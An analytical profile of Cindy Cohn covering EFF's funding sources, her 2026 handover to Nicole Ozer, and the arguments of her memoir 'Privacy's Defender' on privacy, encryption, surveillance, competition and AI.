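Some people suspect EFF of being too close to technology companies. Cohn wrote in her 2024 letter to supporters that EFF takes no government money and is "not beholden to tech giants". Its accounts mostly support her. In the year to June 2015, companies provided $2.3 million of its $16.3 million in public support, or 14%. Two-thirds of that came through Humble Bundle, an online shop whose customers choose a charity to receive part of the price. In the year to June 2024, companies provided $894,100 out of $28.1 million, or about 3%, mostly in gifts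 directed by employees or customers. None of the companies EFF thanked by name (Fastly, DuckDuckGo, Corellium and No Starch Press) is a tech giant.

Cy pres awards deserve more scrutiny. When a class-action settlement leaves money that cannot practically reach the victims, a court may send it to charities that work on a related problem, so a company that has been sued can end up paying its critics. EFF received $1 million from the settlement over Google Buzz, a social network. In 2011 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and seven other privacy groups complained that most of that settlement's charitable money was going to organisations that Google already paid to lobby or consult.

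EFF depends far more on cy pres awards than on corporate gifts. The awards supplied 23% of its public support in the year to June 2015 and 22% in the year to June 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 award money came from a settlement with the bank Wells Fargo, and the rest came from cases against the Cheesecake Factory, the health insurer Anthem and Volusion, a small e-commerce company, so it is hard to describe as Silicon Valley buying influence. The accounts show less about gifts from people who made their fortunes in technology, because EFF counts those gifts as personal ones.

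### The handover

On 9 September 2025, EFF announced that Cohn, then 61, would step down by the middle of 2026. She had decided more than a year earlier, before Donald Trump returned to office, and told the board and senior staff later. In the announcement, she said that it was time to make space for new leadership and that she wanted to get back into the fight for civil liberties more directly than she could while running "a thriving 125-person organization". CircleID's *Digital Rights Defender Steps Aside* quotes her as calling herself "more of a warrior than a manager".

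The board formed a search committee, which hired the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates. In its *Position Specification* (2025), EFF asked for a leader with a record on emerging technologies, "especially AI", who could raise money from a wider range of donors and work well with the staff union. EFF did not require a law degree, although the new director would supervise legal decisions. It estimated the pay at $350,000 to $425,000. Its tax return for the year to June 2023 listed $313,121 for Cohn.

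*The EFF we need now*, written from outside the organisation, proposed more work on tools for auditing the government's use of AI and more support for decentralised internet systems that no single company controls.

On 24 March 2026 the board appointed Nicole Ozer, a civil-liberties lawyer, although the committee had written the job description for a manager and fundraiser. Ozer had founded the technology programme at the ACLU of Northern California and led it from 2004 to 2025. When she was appointed, she was running the new Center for Constitutional Democracy at the University of California's law school in San Francisco.

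Ozer's record fits the direction EFF took under Cohn. EFF credits her with leading the campaign for the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which requires a warrant before the government can obtain electronic information. She also wrote a model law that gives local communities oversight of surveillance systems. By EFF's count, it has inspired 25 laws covering more than 17 million people. Although the board chose an outsider, EFF had worked with Ozer for two decades, and its welcome message described her as almost "family".

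Ozer started on 1 June. FOSS Force's *After 26 Years at EFF, Cindy Cohn Is Handing Reins to Nicole* (2026) had given the same date for Cohn's departure, but Cohn stayed two more weeks. In her first post as director, published on EFF's website in July, Ozer recalled starting her career in the 1990s at nonprofits that gave people access to computers, and wrote that the future of AI "has not been written".

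Cohn left on 16 June 2026. In her farewell that day, *Onward, Friends*, Cohn (2026) wrote that EFF had grown from "a tiny band of fighty people" into a large, established organization. She listed its failures as well as its achievements. It had not ended the third-party doctrine, under which Americans lose much of their constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, and it had not reined in the NSA and FBI "nearly enough".

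Cohn planned to take a few months off to reflect and walk her dogs, then return to legal work, "likely heading back into the courtroom". FOSS Force's *Nicole Ozer Becomes EFF’s Executive Director as Cohn Returns to the Courtroom* (2026) quotes EFF's communications director, Josh Richman, as saying she wanted a role "suing the government". As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a new post.

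### Honours

The National Law Journal recognised Cohn in 2006 for "rushing to the barricades" for online freedom. It named her one of the 50 most influential women lawyers in America in 2007 and one of the 100 most influential lawyers in 2013. The intellectual property section of the State Bar of California gave her its Intellectual Property Vanguard Award in 2010, and the Northern California chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave her its James Madison Freedom of Information Award in 2012. Forbes included her in America's Top 50 Women in Tech in 2018, and The NonProfit Times included her in its Power & Influence Top 50 in 2020. Some biographies also list a 1997 award from California Lawyer magazine, but it is unconfirmed and does not appear in EFF's list of her honours or the biography in the University of Michigan's *A Conversation with Cindy Cohn*.

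## What does Cohn argue in Privacy's Defender and in public about privacy and technology?

MIT Press published Cohn's memoir, *Privacy's Defender*, on 10 March 2026, three months before she left EFF. The book has 233 pages and three parts, on the encryption case, the lawsuits over NSA spying and the national security letters. Cohn tells her own life story between the court scenes. When she was a child, her parents' divorce became town gossip. Hendrix asked her whether this had taught her what privacy is for, and she said she saw the connection mainly in retrospect.

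### A book meant to recruit

"I'm trying to recruit you," Cohn writes in the introduction to *Privacy's Defender*, quoted in Alta Journal. A few books she read as a law student drew her to this kind of work, and she hopes hers will do the same for others, whether or not they are lawyers. She also made this appeal to technical audiences in person. *Cindy Cohn on privacy battles old and new* (Edge, 2026) describes her keynote at SCALE, an open-source software conference in Pasadena, where one theme was what attendees could do to protect rights online.

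She described another motive to The Almanac, a newspaper on the San Francisco Peninsula. She said that most histories of the early internet are about men and the companies they built, while she was a woman who had not built one. She also felt that those histories confused the hackers she knew with the "techbros". About thirty of these hackers, in tie-dye, came to every hearing in *Bernstein* to show the judge that the case mattered.

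The personal chapters are also meant to help civil-liberties lawyers stay in the work. Cohn points out that the government's lawyers have thirty-year careers, so if lawyers on her side burn out after two or three years, that side will always have less experience. She writes about what kept her going, including a group of friends who put on a small music festival every year, where she is not in charge of anything. EFF's staff coped with a joke about an "outrage stick" that they passed around so that one person could be furious while the others stayed calm.

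Cohn was discussing an ordinary commercial deal for *Privacy's Defender* with an agent when Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, made her reconsider. Such a deal was unlikely to allow a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and share a work on stated conditions. EFF has long supported these licences, and Cohn decided that a closed book would be inconsistent with her values. She turned to academic publishers and reached a compromise with MIT Press, under which the book stays under an ordinary licence for a year and becomes open around 10 March 2027. She told an Internet Archive audience that she would have preferred an open licence from the start, but understood that a publisher needs time to earn its money back. All proceeds from hard copies go to EFF.

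Cohn also planned a podcast of interviews with people from the book. It was due in June 2026, but EFF released the first episode of "Privacy's Defenders" on 29 September, with an introduction by Richman. Later episodes have covered encryption and the secret room at AT&T, and the 1 December episode covered government spying and gag orders.

### Privacy as a check on power

Cohn writes that "privacy is a check on power," a line quoted in KQED's *Fighting for Internet Privacy in an Increasingly Surveilled World*. She rejects the idea that privacy is "a tarp you put over your head" to hide wrongdoing. She told the Internet Archive audience that people with little power need a zone of protection from people with more, who might use what they know to repress them or stop them from gaining power.

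Cohn argues that citizens in a democracy must be able to replace their government, which requires organising against it. If the people in office know nearly everything that citizens say to each other, an opposition cannot form. The secret ballot protects voters for the same reason. Cohn applies the argument to families too. Someone planning to leave a violent partner needs to keep the plan secret, and a gay teenager may need privacy from hostile parents. For conservatives who read the Constitution by its original meaning, she offers a historical example, telling Privacy Guides that Thomas Jefferson in Paris and John Adams in London used ciphers to keep the British from reading their letters.

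Cohn also calls privacy "a team sport". Investigators work through contacts, so a careless person who thinks nobody would target them can expose a friend who is at much greater risk. This is a good answer to "I have nothing to hide" because it does not depend on persuading people that they are in danger themselves.

The theory is less helpful in deciding whose privacy to protect. Powerful people want privacy too, and an abuser can use an encrypted app as easily as a victim can. If privacy matters because it limits power, then officials and large companies should have less of it than ordinary people. The law can make that distinction, for example by forcing police departments to release records, but encryption cannot. Cohn defends strong encryption for everyone because she thinks weakening it for some people would weaken it for all.

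### Why she will not choose between companies and the state

When Privacy Guides asked Cohn whether campaigners should now worry more about companies than governments, she called this "a false choice". In her account, government spying has always depended on private companies. The NSA tapped AT&T's cables, and the FBI sent secret letters to phone and internet companies because they held the records.

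The government now also buys information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Cohn calls the government their biggest customer and says agencies use the data in all sorts of investigations, far beyond national security. She doubts that anyone can stop the government misusing personal data without first limiting what companies collect. In her interview with Thomson, she advised businesses to collect only the data they need and to delete it as soon as the law allows. A company can fight an improper demand for data, as Yahoo once did in the secret surveillance court, but most will comply, and often they have no choice.

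Cohn thinks that people angry at technology companies have been too easy on the telephone companies. She told Thomson that AT&T and Verizon are the biggest players in working with the NSA, and that she has seen no sign that they want to resist.

She also worries about "jawboning", in which officials improperly pressure companies to do what the government wants. By her account this used to be rare, and people on the political right complained about it when the Biden administration pressed companies to remove posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. She says the Trump administration has increased it "tremendously". Her main example is ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, which Apple removed from its store under government pressure. Because two app stores dominate the market, officials need to persuade only two companies to make an app unavailable to most people.

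Cohn concludes from this that the government would find it much harder to strong-arm a larger number of competing companies. Her own cases partly support her. The small company CREDO fought its national security letter in court, while AT&T cooperated with the NSA. But Yahoo was very large when it resisted, and a small company may not be able to afford the lawyers. EFF represented CREDO for free. Competition makes it more likely that some company will refuse but does not guarantee that the refusal will succeed.

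### Security and the teeter-totter

Cohn rejects the idea, common among politicians, that privacy and security are a trade-off. She compares it to a teeter-totter and says security has never worked that way. She blames the Patriot Act for entrenching the idea in American law. Congress passed the act less than two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before the official 9/11 Commission had worked out what went wrong. Officials blamed a "wall" between foreign intelligence and domestic investigation, and asked for more power to collect information. According to Cohn, the commission's report later showed that "our rights were not the problem".

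The report only partly supports her. The commission found that the wall caused harm, since confusion about the rules kept an FBI criminal investigator out of the search for one of the future hijackers in August 2001. But officials had misunderstood the rules and applied them more strictly than the law required, and the government already had the information the investigator needed. This failure to share intelligence is a poor argument for collecting everyone's phone records.

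Encryption is Cohn's best evidence against the trade-off because it protects people from criminals and foreign spies as well as from their own government. Britain and other countries have asked for a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the police read encrypted messages. Cohn told Thomson that nobody can build one that only "good guys" could use. She compared the request to police asking everyone to leave their back door unlocked in case any of them turned out to be criminals. If the police kept a key instead, they might misuse it or someone might steal it.

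Her case against the trade-off is weaker where the government watches particular suspects. A wiretap on a real terrorist takes away that person's privacy and may well make other people safer. Cohn doesn't object to such surveillance when a judge has approved a warrant, but she does object to collecting everything and trusting officials to behave. She told Privacy Guides that intelligence officials used to assure her that internal rules would prevent abuse, but that the Trump administration fired those officials and withdrew their security clearances. Her argument holds even if mass surveillance works, because the safeguards last only while officials who believe in them keep their jobs.

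Cohn wants Congress to limit the use of "national security" as an all-purpose justification. Congress tried to do this after discovering that the Nixon administration had spied on anti-war activists and political opponents, and it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. Cohn thinks the law did not go far enough and that later governments gradually weakened it.

### The quarrel with Barlow

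In February 1996, EFF co-founder John Perry Barlow published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". In it he told the world's governments, which he called "weary giants of flesh and steel", that they had no authority online. Cohn was already suing the US government on Bernstein's behalf, and she disagreed with the declaration as soon as she read it.

Her first objection, a legal one, was that people who use the internet still live somewhere, and police can arrest them there for what they do online. Her second was that Barlow had stated a hope as though it were already true. He wanted a digital world that would treat people equally regardless of race or birthplace. Cohn thought this was a beautiful idea, but many readers concluded that technology would make the world better by itself. She does not think Barlow believed this, and told Privacy Guides that nobody who did would start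 a civil-liberties organisation and hire "fighty lawyers like me". The two became close friends, and she attributes about 80% of their disagreement to his being a poet and her being a litigator.

Barlow also told Cohn, "Nobody gives you your rights. You have to take them," and she agrees. Snowden has argued that people should not have to defend their rights, because the government should have to justify taking them away. Cohn agrees with him that the burden of proof belongs on the government, and she believes that people are born with rights, but she also believes that those rights will not apply online unless people insist on them.

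Her example is Steve Jackson Games, one of EFF's first cases, which began after the Secret Service raided a games publisher that ran an electronic bulletin board. Cohn says the case established that the Fourth Amendment applied to such boards, but the court decided it under two federal privacy statutes. The example still illustrates her general point, because the publisher had to sue before the government would respect protections Congress had already enacted.

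### What she did not see coming

Cohn sometimes compares herself to Cassandra, the figure in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. EFF warned for decades that a future government could use people's stored data against them, and she thinks this is now happening to immigrants and protesters. She admits that she did not foresee the rise of advertising based on surveillance or the takeover of the internet by a few companies.

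When Google began placing advertisements that matched people's search terms, EFF called the practice "creepy, but legal". Cohn still thinks so, but says it was nothing compared with what followed. Companies began to record what people did across the internet and to use that information for much more than advertising. In her interview with The Almanac, she said it increasingly affects what people pay for things, whether they get a mortgage, and which job advertisements they see.

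Cohn missed the consolidation because, in the 1990s, small companies kept replacing large ones. People moved from the search engine AltaVista to Yahoo and then to others, until the turnover stopped with Google. She blames business forces and the refusal of the United States to enforce competition law properly, rather than anyone's inability to build a better search engine. As a constitutional lawyer, she was watching for threats to free speech and for unlawful searches, and she did not work in competition law.

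She was also too pessimistic in expecting the government to come back with a new licensing scheme for encryption after *Bernstein*. It never did, but Snowden's documents showed that it had secretly sought backdoors in companies' products. Cohn told Hendrix that some of these efforts seemed to have succeeded.

### The disagreement with Jon Stewart

Cohn's preference for competition led to an argument with the comedian Jon Stewart on *The Daily Show* on 30 March 2026. TheWrap's *Cindy Cohn Warns Jon Stewart* (2026) describes the exchange. Stewart compared social media to secondhand smoke because algorithms showed him harmful material he had not chosen to see. Cohn replied that users need to be able to leave. She recommended Bluesky, a smaller network, saying it has no algorithm feeding people posts. (Bluesky does offer algorithmic feeds, but users can choose among them or read posts in order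 of time.) She said that a handful of companies now decide what everyone sees. She did not think turning a dictator into "a better dictator" would solve this, and wanted to make the dictators less important instead.

Stewart's comparison to secondhand smoke was stronger than Cohn's reply acknowledged. Secondhand smoke harms people who don't smoke, and people who leave a social network still live among those who use it. If a platform spreads lies about a minority or an election, the people harmed by those lies can't escape by closing their accounts. More choice would help users who dislike their own feeds, but it would do much less for people harmed by what others see.

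Cohn's caution about regulation comes from her experience of how governments use their powers. In Plutopia News Network's *Cindy Cohn*, she argues that blunt internet regulation cannot solve social problems, and that organisations such as EFF should "stress test" proposals for damage to free expression, privacy and vulnerable communities. She wants some regulation, including stronger competition enforcement. She told Stewart that Americans should demand a comprehensive privacy law limiting what companies can track. Such a law would matter even in a competitive market, because small companies can spy on their customers too.

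### Artificial intelligence

Cohn mainly describes AI as making older problems worse. In her farewell post on EFF's website, she wrote that its rise "is supercharging problems we've fought against for years". She told Hendrix that the NSA could do only rudimentary contact chaining after 2001, but that AI lets a government learn much more from the same records. On this view, stored data becomes more dangerous as the tools for analysing it improve, even if nobody adds to it.

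Cohn told The Almanac that AI could be "very problematic" without regulation and limits, and cited as evidence a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to allow its technology to be used for weapons that operate without any human involvement or for domestic surveillance of Americans. "Those are not the lines I would draw," Cohn said, but she thought the refusal on surveillance showed that the people building these systems understood how dangerous AI surveillance could be. OpenAI said it had drawn a similar line, and Cohn left it to readers to decide whether to believe the companies.

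On *The Daily Show*, Stewart complained that AI companies were "strip-mining the totality of human existence" by feeding art, music and poetry into their systems and then keeping the details secret. When he asked what people could do about this, Cohn proposed the privacy law. That law would address companies' use of personal data, but it would have little effect on their use of published poems and songs, which raises questions of copyright and pay.

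Cohn also sees open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as different from ordinary open-source software because they cost so much to train, according to the episode notes for Crazy Wisdom Podcast's *Privacy Is the New Counterculture* (2026), which paraphrase her. She suggested compulsory licensing as one way to widen access. In music, this system lets anyone record a cover of a published song for a set fee without asking the songwriter. A similar rule for AI would need fees high enough for companies to keep paying for training. According to the same notes, Cohn also wants a rule that data collected for one purpose cannot be used for another, which would restrict both AI profiling and older kinds of tracking.

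### How readers received the book

G. S. Hans, who directs a civil-liberties clinic at Cornell Law School, praised the memoir in Alta Journal for making legal work exciting and for not ending with "an artificial victory." He found the material on surveillance law dry, even for a lawyer, and thought readers might need a law degree to follow some passages on the NSA litigation. He also criticized Cohn for not exploring the economics and politics of an internet controlled by a few huge companies, an omission he attributed to EFF's history of suing the government.

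That second criticism is true of the book, but in interviews Cohn clearly explains how those companies became so powerful and makes specific proposals for weakening them. She built the memoir around three lawsuits about government power, so companies appear in it mostly as sources of data for the government. That choice gave her stories with clear opponents, but it left out the subject she admits she was most wrong about.

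The New Oil's *Book Review* also complained that the book sometimes gets too deep "in the weeds" of the law. The reviewer, who works for Privacy Guides and had interviewed Cohn for it, still thought she explained difficult ideas well and warmly recommended the book. Many of the book's other early admirers had ties to Cohn or her cases. Schneier and Snowden, who both endorsed the book, had given sworn statements for EFF's side in court.

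Micah Lee, a friend of Cohn's and former EFF technologist, also recommended the book in *Read Cindy Cohn's new book, Privacy's Defender*, and quoted a passage in which she complains about him. Lee recounts that he communicated with Snowden before the 2013 leaks and helped him try to build a website for a manifesto, which Snowden never published. Cohn was leading EFF's NSA cases at the time, but Lee told nobody at EFF until long afterwards. She writes that this was "something I would have liked to have known".
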